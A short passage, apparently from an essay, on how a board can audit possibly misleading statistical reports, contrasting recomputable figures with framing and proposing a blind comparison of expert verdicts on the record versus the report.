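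For some questions, an auditor can end the regress by recomputing the answer. If the auditor has the original data and counts 120 false alarms, nobody needs to audit the presenter's account of that number. The same is true of any other question that a calculation can settle, and these are also the questions for which a complete template is possible. But a calculation can't settle whether calling the false alarms "the usual price of vigilance" gives the board a fair picture.

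To test what readers conclude from favourable reports, the board could take a random tenth of them and ask one statistician to read the record and another to read only the report, then compare their verdicts. If the second verdict is regularly more favourable, the reports are misleading, and the board can discover this without a list of known tricks. However, the people who read only the report should resemble the board, since its lay members may be easier to mislead than statisticians. The method also relies on the first statistician to judge the record correctly, which becomes harder as AI systems take on work that few people understand.
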